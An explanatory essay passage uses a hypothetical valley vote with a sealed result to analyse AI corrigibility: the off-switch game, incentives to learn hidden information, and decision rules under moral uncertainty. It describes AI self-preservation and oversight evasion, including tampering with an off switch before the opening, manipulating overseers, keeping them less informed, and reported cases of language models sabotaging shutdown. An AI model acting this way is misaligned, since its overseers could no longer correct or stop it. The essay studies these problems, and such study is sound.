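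Nobody seems to have applied the method to a hidden result. In the valley, it could mean rewarding the AI for what it predicts it would score if it left the envelope shut, plus 1 point for leaving it shut. Preparing for both projects would then earn 71 with the envelope shut and 70 with it open. This works only while the AI doesn't know the result. After a leak, it would use the result in its predictions, and starting the winning project would appear to be worth 100. Hudson also notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage an AI from blocking a change when it gives up nothing by doing so. With a sealed result, the equivalent might be reading a tally sheet left on a desk.

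Hudson's proof and experiments are encouraging, but they cover only a formal model, small grids and instructions in a prompt. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes building an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem.

Indifference also doesn't guarantee that an AI will leave the envelope alone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a method that trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and the longer game has more coins to collect. The trained agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a high "safety tax". An AI trained to be similarly neutral about knowing the result would open the envelope about half the time. The assembly has already accepted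 the loss of 30 points from not knowing, but it needs an AI that at least slightly prefers not to look.

### Scoring the interim by a separate draw

Another way to make the result useless to the AI is to judge its interim work without using the result. This is a new construction, not a published proposal. Just before the opening, an official draws a lot with a 0.6 chance of naming the reservoir and a 0.4 chance of naming the forest. These odds match the AI's initial credences about the vote, but the draw is otherwise unrelated to it. Valuers then score the AI on how well it has prepared the site for the project drawn. After the opening, the assembly builds the project that won the vote.

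Preparing for both scores 70 whichever project is drawn. Starting the reservoir scores 60 on average, and starting the forest scores 40. If the AI learns in month two that the forest won the vote, these scores don't change, so it keeps preparing for both. It can't gain by learning the result of the draw early either, because the draw hasn't happened yet.

The most similar published method is one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's, which they illustrate with a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to visitors it judges old enough to drink, and later earns a reward for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. It therefore gives wristbands to everybody, which earns it 0.99 points per visitor, compared with about 0.5 if it judges honestly. Their solution is to count drinks only for the 1 per cent of visitors whose age a human happens to check. The robot can't influence who those visitors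 are, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. In both schemes the score depends on a random event the machine can't affect. But the robot still has a reason to learn each visitor's age, whereas learning who won the vote gives the AI no information about the draw.

The scheme fails if the AI's score also depends on what happens after the opening. Suppose half its score comes from the draw and half from the project that the assembly actually builds. If the AI learns that the reservoir won, starting it is worth half of 60 plus half of 100, or 80, which beats the 70 for preparing. If it learns that the forest won, starting the forest is worth 70, the same as preparing. Learning the result early is therefore worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. If only a quarter of the score comes from the draw, it is worth 18. Even a small weight on the real project would lead the AI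 to use the result to choose between two access roads that score equally well in the draw.

The assembly could avoid this by using one AI until the result is opened and another afterwards, and scoring the first only on the draw. It would have to pay for the handover, and for valuers who can judge how well the site would suit a project that may never exist.

The odds of the draw matter too. If they were 0.9 to 0.1 in favour of the reservoir, starting the reservoir would score 90, and the AI would start it even after learning that the forest had won. An even draw prevents this because starting either project scores 50, while preparing for both still scores 70. But after a vote that probably favoured the reservoir, an even draw gives up the 20 points the AI could have expected to gain by starting it.

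### Removing the choices that depend on the result

A designer can also make the result useless to the AI by taking away the choices it would inform. Armstrong's 2015 paper describes the extreme case, in which an agent can't affect the world at all. If the agent wants to learn its values only to make better decisions, it then doesn't care whether it learns them.

The assembly can limit the AI to actions that would be right under either result, rather than take away all its powers. If the AI may only prepare for both projects or stand idle, preparing scores 70 and standing idle scores 50 whichever project won, so learning the result early gains it nothing. If the assembly also lets it start the reservoir, learning the result early raises its expected score by 18 points, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the result would let it score 100 instead of 70.

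Small choices in how the AI prepares can bring back some of the incentive to learn the result early. Suppose the AI can favour one project in its preparations, scoring 75 if that project won and 60 if it lost. Without the result, even-handed preparation is still best, because it scores 70 while favouring the reservoir averages 69. With the result, the AI can favour the winner and score 75, so knowing is worth 5 points. An inspector would find this bias much harder to spot than a half-built dam.

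This approach depends less on the AI's motives than the others do. *The Law of Stop* argues that nobody can guarantee from inside an agent that it will stop, and recommends gates and permissions that limit what it can do. In the valley, contractors could refuse to fell trees without a second signature, whatever the AI knew or wanted. The limits could also be less rigid than a list of permitted actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a method that penalises actions that greatly change an agent's ability to achieve other goals. It adjusts its limits during operation to guarantee a bound on the rate of violations. Even a low rate may be too high here, because a single violation could be enough for contractors to fell the forest.

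Restrictions don't lower the AI's expected score at a credence of 0.6, since it would prepare for both projects anyway. At 0.9 they lower it by 20 points, because the AI would otherwise start the reservoir and expect to score 90.

### A shorter interim

If the benefit of knowing the result early builds up evenly over twelve months, a three-month interim reduces it from 30 points to 7.5. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the penalty then has to exceed 75 points instead of 300.

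The benefit of learning the result early may not accumulate evenly. Suppose 20 of the 30 points depend on which equipment the AI orders in the first week, and the other 10 accumulate over the year. With a three-month interim, the AI could still gain 22.5 points by learning the result early. The assembly would do better to postpone the order until the result is opened, even if the equipment then arrived late. Opening the result sooner also gives objectors less time before the AI knows who lost.

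Compensation, independent scoring and restricted powers can each remove the incentive to learn the result early, but only under certain conditions. Penalties are meant to outweigh the incentive rather than remove it, and a shorter interim reduces it.

| Remedy | What the AI can still gain by learning early | What the remedy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction of 400 points, 10% chance of detection | 30 points, against an expected loss of 40 | The AI avoids useful conversations and has a reason to hide what it knows |
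| Compensating term | Nothing from detected learning, but up to 24 points from a forecast that stops at 0.94 | The assembly has to guard the seal and the term itself |
| Independent scoring | Nothing if only the draw counts, or 6 points if the real project counts for half | Valuers and a handover, plus 20 points if the AI's credence is 0.9 and the draw is even |
| Only even-handed actions allowed | Nothing, or 5 points if the AI can lean towards one project | Nothing at a credence of 0.6, but 20 points at 0.9 |
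| Three-month interim | 7.5 points, or more if early decisions matter most | Less time for impartial work and objections |

Restricting the AI's powers seems the best first step, because outsiders can enforce the restrictions without knowing what the AI has learned. If some room for bias remains and knowing the result early is worth 5 points, a six-month interim would reduce that value to about 2.5 points. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, a penalty just above 25 points would be enough to deter the AI from looking at the result on the first day.

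## Does ignorance of the result make the AI easier to correct?

Some researchers hope to make AI systems easier to control by leaving them unsure what people want. An unsure AI has a reason to defer, meaning to let a human stop or overrule it, because it can learn from the human's decision. An AI waiting for a sealed result is also unsure, but this gives it a reason to defer only if its overseers know something relevant that it doesn't. If what they know is the result of the vote, their answers can reveal the sealed result to the AI.

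### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know how much she would value a particular action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The payoff is the action's value to her if the robot acts, and 0 if the robot is switched off.

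The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated the game with Rob, an AI assistant that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. In Neth's account, Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she says no, the outcome is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30, or 18, on average.

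The 8 points Rob gains by asking come from the bad bookings that Alice would block. There is a 40 per cent chance that she would dislike the hotel, by 20 points on average, and 0.4 × 20 is 8. If *U* is the value of the action to the human and E stands for an average, the general formula is

gain from asking = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The left-hand term is what the robot would lose by switching itself off when the action is good, and the right-hand term is what it would lose by acting when the action is bad. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

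The gain from asking shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. Rob still asks, but gains only half a point.

The human's judgement also has to be good enough to be worth consulting. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

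### Overseers who know the result

Nobody seems to have applied this game to a sealed vote, so the figures for the valley are derived from it here. Suppose the overseer knows which project won. The AI proposes starting the reservoir and waits. If the reservoir won, the overseer approves and the AI scores 100. If the forest won, the overseer switches the AI off for the rest of the year, the site stands idle, and the assembly then carries out the forest project, so the AI scores 50. If the AI's credence that the reservoir won is 0.6, asking has an expected score of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80, compared with 70 for preparing for both projects without asking.

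| Credence that the reservoir won | Best plan without asking | Proposing the reservoir and waiting | Gain from asking | Overseer error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 70 | 80 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 85 | 15 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 95 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The AI doesn't gain most from asking when it is least certain. At a credence of 0.5, the overseer would reject the proposal half the time, and the AI can fall back on a safe plan worth 70. Having a good plan for both results therefore gives the AI less reason to consult anyone.

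The last column assumes that overseers sometimes approve the wrong project or stop the right one. Neth argues that a capable AI will expect some misleading answers, because people misspeak, lie, deceive themselves or answer strategically. When Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, Rob will book it without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2 per cent. With the earlier range of −40 to 60, the threshold is about 31 per cent.

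Whether the machine defers then depends on the probabilities it started with. Neth considers this a serious weakness, because making a machine uncertain was meant to avoid having to specify its goal correctly in advance, and specifying its initial probabilities correctly may be just as hard. If an AI in the valley misread the polls and so reached a credence of 0.99, it would ignore an overseer who is wrong 2 per cent of the time, even when the overseer was trying to correct that mistake.

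### Answers that break the seal

Neth points out that a machine that defers gives up the option of hearing the overseer's answer and then doing something else. In the valley, that option is valuable even if the overseer never makes a mistake, because the AI learns from a rejection that the forest won. If it could evade the stop, it would start the forest reserve at once and score 100. Hearing the answer while staying free to disobey is therefore worth 100, and obeying is worth 80. The AI gains 10 points by asking, but would gain another 20 by disobeying a refusal.

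If the overseer knows the result, the AI might be able to infer it without asking, by watching which reports the overseer reads closely or which invoices get paid quickly.

The AI can learn about the vote by asking its overseers only if their answers depend on the result, but such answers reveal the result, as with the clerk and the turbines. This reason for deference therefore conflicts with the seal.

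### Overseers who don't know the result

Suppose the assembly has sealed the result from everyone, and the overseer approves or rejects plans for reasons unrelated to the vote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared being switched off by a human whose choice is unrelated to the action's value to being struck by lightning. Asking such an overseer scores an average of acting and being switched off, so it can't beat the better of the two. If preparing for both projects scores 70, being switched off scores 50, and the overseer approves nine times in ten, asking scores 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50, or 68. The AI does better to go ahead without asking.

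Garber, Subramani and colleagues proved a more general version in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). In their model, the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. When nobody has seen the count, the overseers know little more about the vote than a well-informed AI does, apart from how they themselves voted.

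But most corrections an assembly might want to make are unrelated to who won. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI's plan for preparing the site would drive a road through graves that only the residents know about, which would reduce its score to 0. If the AI goes ahead, its expected score is 0.9 × 70, or 63. If it asks an overseer who knows where the graves are, and stands idle if the overseer objects, its expected score is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 50, or 68, which is 5 points higher.

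An AI that knew the result would gain just as much by asking first, since building the winner without asking would be worth 90 and asking first would be worth 95. Not knowing the result therefore gives the AI no extra reason to ask about the graves. An overseer who doesn't know the result can't reveal it by answering, so the assembly should choose overseers who know the valley well but haven't seen the count.

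### When each side knows something different

Even so, the AI will know things that its overseers don't, especially after a year of surveys. Garber and colleagues show that this can lead an AI to act without asking, even when it shares the human's goal and the human is perfectly rational.

In their example, an AI helps a human delete files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code scores 0, and running it scores as follows.

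| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. She refuses on version 1.0, where running the code would average −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would average 2, so the pair scores 1 overall. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The human can then infer from a question that the code is modern, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The pair then scores (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4, or 1.75.

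In the valley, perhaps only the overseer knows where the graves are and only the AI knows the condition of the ground. If their messages are too limited to share all of this, the AI may help the assembly most by asking about some plans and going ahead with others.

Garber and colleagues prove that giving overseers more information can make an AI ask them less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks a human who can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the AI runs one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected score rises from 1 to 4/3. They also prove that withholding information from the AI can make it defer less, so a seal could, in principle, make an AI harder to correct.

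Letting the AI send messages doesn't reliably help either. If it can pass on everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the human without loss. But if its set of messages is limited, adding one more can make an AI that always waited almost never wait.

Overseers may also fail to consider why the AI is asking. Garber and colleagues found that giving such an overseer more information can sometimes lower the score, which gives the AI a reason to keep her less informed. An AI that writes the survey reports for the valley would have many chances to do that.

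These results assume that asking is free, that the human and the AI have the same goal, that the human is rational and that they make a single decision. The examples prove what can happen, but the researchers leave open how often similar situations arise in practice. In the valley, the AI makes hundreds of decisions over a year, and each answer can affect what it knows when it makes the next decision.

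### An AI that can find out for itself

In the original off-switch game, the robot can learn about its goal only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot had other sources of information, it might do better to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about its goal, a human's decision to stop it gives it no new information, and a machine that predicts this may resist being stopped even while it is still uncertain about its goal.

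The AI in the valley has other sources, such as polls, residents' remarks and the seal itself. Suppose again that the benefit of knowing the result builds up evenly over the year. If the AI prepares for both projects and finds out who won after *m* months, it scores

70 + 30 × (12 − *m*) / 12

Proposing the reservoir is worth 80 when the overseer knows the result. The AI therefore does better on its own if it expects to learn the result within eight months.

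Defenders of the uncertainty approach have replied that we should ask whether the machine is right to resist being stopped. If the true goal is among the possibilities it considers, and it has weighed the evidence properly, it resists only when stopping it would be bad for people by their own standards. On this view, the real dangers are that the designers left out the true goal, or that competition favours machines that act effectively over machines with accurate beliefs.

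This reply works well for the vote itself, because there are only two hypotheses and one of them is true. If an AI has correctly worked out that the reservoir won, and it resists an official who would rather have a forest, it is doing what the assembly decided. But the assembly also doesn't want a dam built on a geological fault, and neither hypothesis about the vote covers that.

A more cautious reply is that uncertainty can't replace a method of learning that eventually reaches the right goal, but may still be useful if the machine won't run out of things to learn for a long time. With a sealed vote, that happens within a year. A machine might also learn that people want to be able to correct it, even if it doesn't learn everything else they value. This is more promising for a sealed vote, because the assembly wants a working off switch whichever project won.

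Others don't regard resistance to shutdown as the main problem. They could accept a machine that pursued its best estimate of human goals, even if it refused to be switched off, provided its designers had correctly specified its initial probabilities and the connection between what people do and what they want. Their objection is that specifying these correctly is as hard as the original problem. Such a machine would be aligned with people's goals but not open to correction. An assembly that may learn new facts or vote again needs an AI that is open to correction as well as faithful to the first vote.

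### What happens at the opening

When the AI learns the result, its credence in that result becomes 1, and its overseers can no longer tell it anything about the vote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot certain of the human's goal has a reason not to wait for her decision unless she is perfectly rational. If she is, the robot does equally well whether or not it waits.

Suppose the AI has prepared for both projects and can still score 70 points by finishing the one that won. If overseers wrongly stop the work 5 per cent of the time, and each wrong stop loses the AI 20 points, asking them about the choice of project gains it nothing and loses it 1 point on average. On the first day, with the same error rate, proposing the reservoir to someone who knew the result would have gained the AI 7.5 points.

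Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, reached similar conclusions for a robot that learns a human's preferences from her choices. If the robot is certain what she wants and she sometimes chooses wrongly, deferring is never its best option. If communication causes delay or some other loss, a robot that is certain what she wants never defers, even if she is perfectly rational. In the valley, an approval form that takes a day to process could be enough to stop such an AI from deferring.

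An AI that is certain of the result can stop deferring to humans even if it is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot estimated a human's preferences from 30 imperfect comparisons. Versions that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred to the human, but one that kept only its best estimate never did. Likewise, an AI that thinks there is a 60% chance the reservoir won, but treats this as certain, would act as though it had already seen the result.

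The timing is unfortunate, because the opening is also when the AI can start flooding or planting the valley. Since it knows the date in advance, it could foresee that it will soon lose points for mistaken stops. It would then have a reason to tamper with the off switch before the opening, so that the switch works until then and fails afterwards.

### Deference that outlasts the seal

An AI can be certain of the vote's result and still doubt its own work. *The Veto Variable* counts an agent's goal as settled only if the agent thinks that being overruled would neither teach it anything about the goal nor correct its mistakes in pursuing it. An AI that expects engineers to catch errors in its dam design would therefore still have a reason to let them stop it after the result is unsealed.

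If the AI has no such doubts, caring about people doesn't ensure it will respect their decisions. *The Veto Variable* argues that such an agent can gain by manipulating the few people who hold the off switch, without harming anyone else. Suppose it values the total welfare of 5,000 residents and could recover 1 per cent of its goal by manipulating its overseers. Under the paper's assumptions, it would be deterred only if at least 50 residents shared the power to stop it. That figure depends on a ratio that the paper sets to one without evidence, so it is more useful as a warning about small committees than as a rule for committee size.

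Another approach is to train the AI to defer regardless of what it knows. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) studied an agent that repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can overrule the agent only when it asks. Both learn from penalties for asking, overseeing, and unsafe actions.

In one experiment, researchers put lava on an agent's usual route across a grid after its original training. The human did not know the agent's destination and, when intervening, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask when it came near the lava, and reached its destination safely. The method also reduced safety violations when two language models played the agent and the human in simulated tasks involving software tools.

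Overman and Bayati prove that, if the costs and penalties meet certain conditions, any extra independence that benefits the agent can't harm the human. A penalty for clearing ground without asking could therefore keep working after the result is unsealed, because it doesn't depend on the AI's ignorance of the vote. But the assembly would have to set the penalties correctly and detect violations, and nobody could overrule an AI that chose not to ask.

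*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes giving the shutdown instruction strict priority over the task. The AI would then obey a stop whether its credence was 0.6 or 1. The paper acknowledges that it is hard to teach a machine this priority from examples of human preferences, because whether people want it to shut down depends on what they have just told it.

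Current training doesn't guarantee such obedience. The same paper describes experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers usually put instructions that should take precedence. The experiments didn't test whether a model unsure of its goal would resist less. An assembly would need to test its AI both with and without the result, because an AI that obeys every order to stop before it learns who won might disobey afterward.

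## How should the AI act before the result is opened?

Nobody will be correcting the AI for most of the interim, so it needs a rule for choosing between plans on its own. So far it has always taken the plan with the highest expected value. Under that rule, at a credence of 0.6 it hedges, choosing a plan for how it fares across all the possible results, and prepares for both projects. Once its credence in either result passes 0.7, it stops hedging and starts the more likely project. Other rules lead to different choices, and a wrong choice may be impossible to undo.

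### Rules that don't take an average

The simplest alternative is to back the more likely result. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty, the problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, call the equivalent rule "my favourite theory". In the valley, an AI following this rule would start the reservoir, for an expected score of 60. It would still do so at a credence of 0.51, even though the expected score would then be 51, compared with 70 for preparing for both results.

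This rule also depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, a weakness that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) discuss in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Suppose the ballot offered a large reservoir, a small reservoir and a forest, and the AI gives them credences of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.4. The forest is the most likely single result, so the AI starts planting, although there is a 60 per cent chance that a reservoir won.

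Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that backing the favourite over several decisions sometimes leads to a series of choices that is worse, in expectation, by the standards of every theory the person takes seriously. Something similar could happen in the valley. In month two, with a credence of 0.6 that the reservoir won, the AI fells some trees, which gains 1 point if the reservoir won and loses 10 if the forest did. By month eight, new evidence has lowered that credence to 0.4, so the AI breaks up the dam's test foundations, which gains 1 point if the forest won and loses 10 if the reservoir did. Whichever project won, the AI ends up 9 points worse off than if it had done neither.

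Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggested a more careful version for systems with uncertain goals. The system takes the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the runner-up's by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. Starting the reservoir has a 0.6 probability of being the best plan and starting the forest 0.4, so the AI starts the reservoir if the required margin is 0.1 and asks for supervision if it is 0.3. It never decides by itself to prepare for both, because that isn't the best plan under either result. Preparing for both never goes badly wrong, but the rule ignores this advantage because it counts only each plan's chance of being best.

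Two cautious rules ignore the credences. Under the first, the AI picks the plan with the best worst case. Preparing for both projects scores at least 70, standing idle scores at least 50, and starting either project could score 0, so the AI prepares for both. Under the second, the AI picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between its score and the highest score it could have got under the actual result. Preparing for both has a regret of 30 whichever project won, while starting the wrong project has a regret of 100, so the AI again prepares for both. Both rules lead to this choice even at a credence of 0.99 that a particular project won, when preparing for both scores 29 points less on average than starting that project.

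### When one result has more at stake

All the scores so far assume that success is worth 100 points whichever project won. Suppose the drafters decide that a forest matters five times as much to the people who voted for it as a reservoir does to its supporters, and multiply every forest score by 5. Starting the forest reserve is now worth 0.4 × 500, or 200. Preparing for both is worth 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 350, or 182. The AI therefore starts the forest on the first day, even though the reservoir is more likely to have won.

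If *k* is the multiplier, preparing for both is worth 42 + 28*k*, starting the forest is worth 40*k*, and starting the reservoir is worth 60. The AI therefore prepares for both only if *k* is between about 0.64 and 3.5. If the multiplier is large enough, even a tiny credence can decide the choice. An AI that was 99 per cent sure the reservoir had won would still start the forest for any multiplier above 231.

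Philosophers call this fanaticism. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate it with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes her life to helping them because about 10^19 are alive at any time. They leave open whether her choice is a mistake. In the valley, fanaticism would clearly defeat the purpose of the vote.

The cautious rules don't solve the problem of scale. With the multiplier at 5, the maximum regret is 150 for preparing for both and 100 for starting the forest, so under the least-regret rule the AI starts the forest. Under the best-worst-case rule it still prepares for both, but that changes if the drafters subtract 200 from all the original forest scores to reflect how little the assembly would like any outcome after a forest vote. The AI then starts the forest, because the worst score for doing so is −100, compared with −130 for preparing. The subtraction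 doesn't change which plan has the highest expected value, because it lowers every plan's expected value by the same amount.

Moral theories pose the same difficulty because each has its own scale. One version of utilitarianism counts total wellbeing and another counts average wellbeing. We can use either to measure how much better one option is than another, but neither provides a way to convert its units into the other's.

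Drafters who don't want to assign scores could use rankings alone. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend the Borda rule from voting theory when moral theories only rank the options. Under each possible result, a plan gets the number of plans ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its final score is the average across results, weighted by the AI's credence in each. In the valley, preparing for both scores 1, starting the reservoir 0.6, starting the forest −0.6 and standing idle −1. Multiplying the forest scores by 5 doesn't change any rankings, so the AI still prepares for both.

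But rankings discard too much information about the scores. Preparing for both would get the same 1 point if it scored 51 instead of 70. The answer also depends on plans that nobody would choose. If standing idle isn't on the list, starting the reservoir gets 0.4 points and preparing for both gets 0, so the AI starts the reservoir.

### Giving each result an equal say

If the drafters do have scores but don't know how to compare them, they can put the two sets on a common scale. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good under every theory and the worst as equally bad, a method called range normalisation. In the valley, it shrinks the forest scores from a range of 0 to 500 back to 0 to 100, and the AI prepares for both.

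Lockhart compared his principle to counting all votes equally, however strongly the voters feel, which makes it a natural choice for carrying out a vote. The principle assumes that the stakes are the same whether the forest or the reservoir won. That may be false, but the assembly made the same simplification when it gave everybody one ballot.

A single terrible option can stretch the scale. Suppose someone adds a plan to blast the whole valley without a survey, which scores 0 if the reservoir won and −400 if the forest did. The forest scores now span 500 points, so range normalisation divides every difference between them by five. The AI then starts the reservoir because of a plan it would never have chosen. To address the general problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the scale using only plans that no other plan beats or matches under every result. The blasting plan would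 then drop out, and the AI would go back to preparing.

*Moral Uncertainty* gives another objection to range normalisation. Sophie is 99 per cent sure of a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion lives, and has a 1 per cent credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes a lie as bad under the absolute theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so Sophie mustn't lie. The same would be true if her credence in the absolute theory were 0.000001 per cent.

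MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer variance normalisation. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, so it depends on every option's score, not just the highest and lowest. Scaling each theory to the same variance reduces the influence of theories whose scores are almost all at one extreme or the other.

The two methods can also give different results in the valley. Suppose the forest's supporters care only whether the old trees survive, and the AI has four plans.

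| Plan | Score if the reservoir won | Score if the forest won |
|---|---|---|
| Large reservoir over the old trees | 100 | 0 |
| Small reservoir that spares the old trees | 50 | 100 |
| Small reservoir over the old trees | 50 | 0 |
| Leave the valley alone | 0 | 100 |

Both columns run from 0 to 100, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged. At a credence of 0.6, the small reservoir that spares the trees is worth 70 and the large reservoir 60. But the forest scores are all at the extremes, so their spread is wider. Variance normalisation shrinks the differences between them to about 71 per cent, the small reservoir's value drops to about 58, and the AI builds the large one. Giving the forest's supporters less influence because they want one simple thing seems hard to justify.

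Designers must also decide whether to set the scale once or anew for each decision. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues for setting it once, across all the decisions someone might face. Rescaling each time can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and then C over A, and it prevents any decision from mattering more to one theory than to another.

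Suppose buying tree seed would lose 1 point if the reservoir won and gain 20 if the forest did. On a fixed scale, the purchase is worth 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 1, or 7.4 points. If the AI rescales for this one decision, the loss of 1 and the gain of 20 become the same size, and it refuses because the reservoir is more likely to have won. It would follow the more likely result in every yes-or-no choice on which the two results disagree, even though each choice looked fair on its own.

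The drafters of a mandate can avoid much of this by setting the exchange rate themselves before the vote. The assembly could declare that full success is worth 100 and complete failure 0 whichever option wins, and apply that scale to the whole year. It shouldn't ask the two camps to report their own stakes, because campaigners have good reason to exaggerate. *Moral Uncertainty* points out that this problem doesn't arise with moral theories, which can't lie about their scores.

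### Bargaining between the two results

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt explored a method that needs no exchange rate. They imagine the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. Each party has a fallback score, *d*, which it gets if the talks fail. The best plan is the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, each raised to the power of its credence. If *u* is the score of a plan, in the valley this is

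(*u*ᵣ − *d*ᵣ)^0.6 × (*u*ₓ − *d*ₓ)^0.4

where r stands for the reservoir and x for the forest. With both fallbacks at 0, preparing for both gives 70, standing idle gives 50 and starting either project gives 0. Multiplying the forest scores by 5 multiplies every product by about 1.9, so the order doesn't change.

An example in the paper has the same structure as the valley, with options worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to the two parties. Bargaining and expected value both favor the middle option at any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, but they differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8, an AI using expected value always starts the reservoir. An AI using bargaining starts it with a probability of one third and otherwise prepares for both. That probability rises to two thirds at a credence of 0.9.

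The fallback can make a large difference. If the fallback is for the AI to stand idle, which scores 50 under either result, the forest party can refuse any bargain that gives it less than 50 on average. At a credence of 0.8, the AI then starts the reservoir with a probability of only about 10 per cent, and that probability never passes 29 per cent, even when the credence is close to 1. In a real negotiation the fallback is whatever would happen without a deal, but this negotiation is a metaphor, so the drafters would have to choose the fallback, and their choice would determine much of the outcome.

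Bargaining is also sensitive to how someone groups decisions together. In the paper, Jenny is evenly divided between two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Under one theory, the choice about money matters greatly and the choice about killing matters slightly, while the other theory reverses these priorities. If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should give to reducing extinction risk and not kill, which gives each theory 9 out of a possible 10. An AI that bargained over each road and each purchase separately would likewise miss trades that suited both possible results.

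Another weakness is that the method considers only each party's average score. If preparing for both scored only 50, bargaining would rate it the same as a coin toss between starting the reservoir and starting the forest. In a 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to maximising expected value on a suitably normalised scale. The published version leaves the question open.

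| Rule | Plan with the original scores | Plan with forest scores × 5 | What it assumes about the stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Prepare for both | Start the forest | The scores are comparable as written |
| Back the likelier result | Start the reservoir | Start the reservoir | The stakes don't matter |
| Best worst case | Prepare for both | Prepare for both | The levels are comparable, and credences don't matter |
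| Least regret | Prepare for both | Start the forest | The gaps are comparable, and credences don't matter |
| Borda rule | Prepare for both | Prepare for both | Only the order of the plans matters |
| Expected value after range or variance normalisation | Prepare for both | Prepare for both | Each result has the same amount at stake |
| Bargaining | Prepare for both | Prepare for both | The two scales need no comparison, but each result needs a fallback |

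Maximizing expected value on a scale the assembly sets seems the most practical rule. It takes account of evidence, and the assembly can inspect the numbers in advance. But at a credence of 0.8, it would let the AI destroy the forest despite a one in five chance that the assembly had voted to keep it.

### Keeping both results achievable

An option-preserving action leaves every possible result achievable at little loss. Preparing for both results does this, but clearing the valley floor doesn't. Doing nothing may also fail to preserve options, because a permit for the dam may lapse or a planting season may pass, which is why the idle plan scores only 50.

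*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes giving an agent extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later. The agent loses part of this extra reward if it breaks something and makes a future task impossible, so designers don't have to list everything it mustn't break. The method still works when the current task requires some irreversible steps.

A crude version of the method would give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. For example, an AI rewarded for keeping a forest possible might stop residents from cutting firewood. The paper's method compares the agent's options with those it would have had under a default course of action, so the agent gains nothing by preventing changes that would have happened anyway. The paper does not extend this guarantee to environments that involve chance, such as a valley full of people, but lists that as future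 work.

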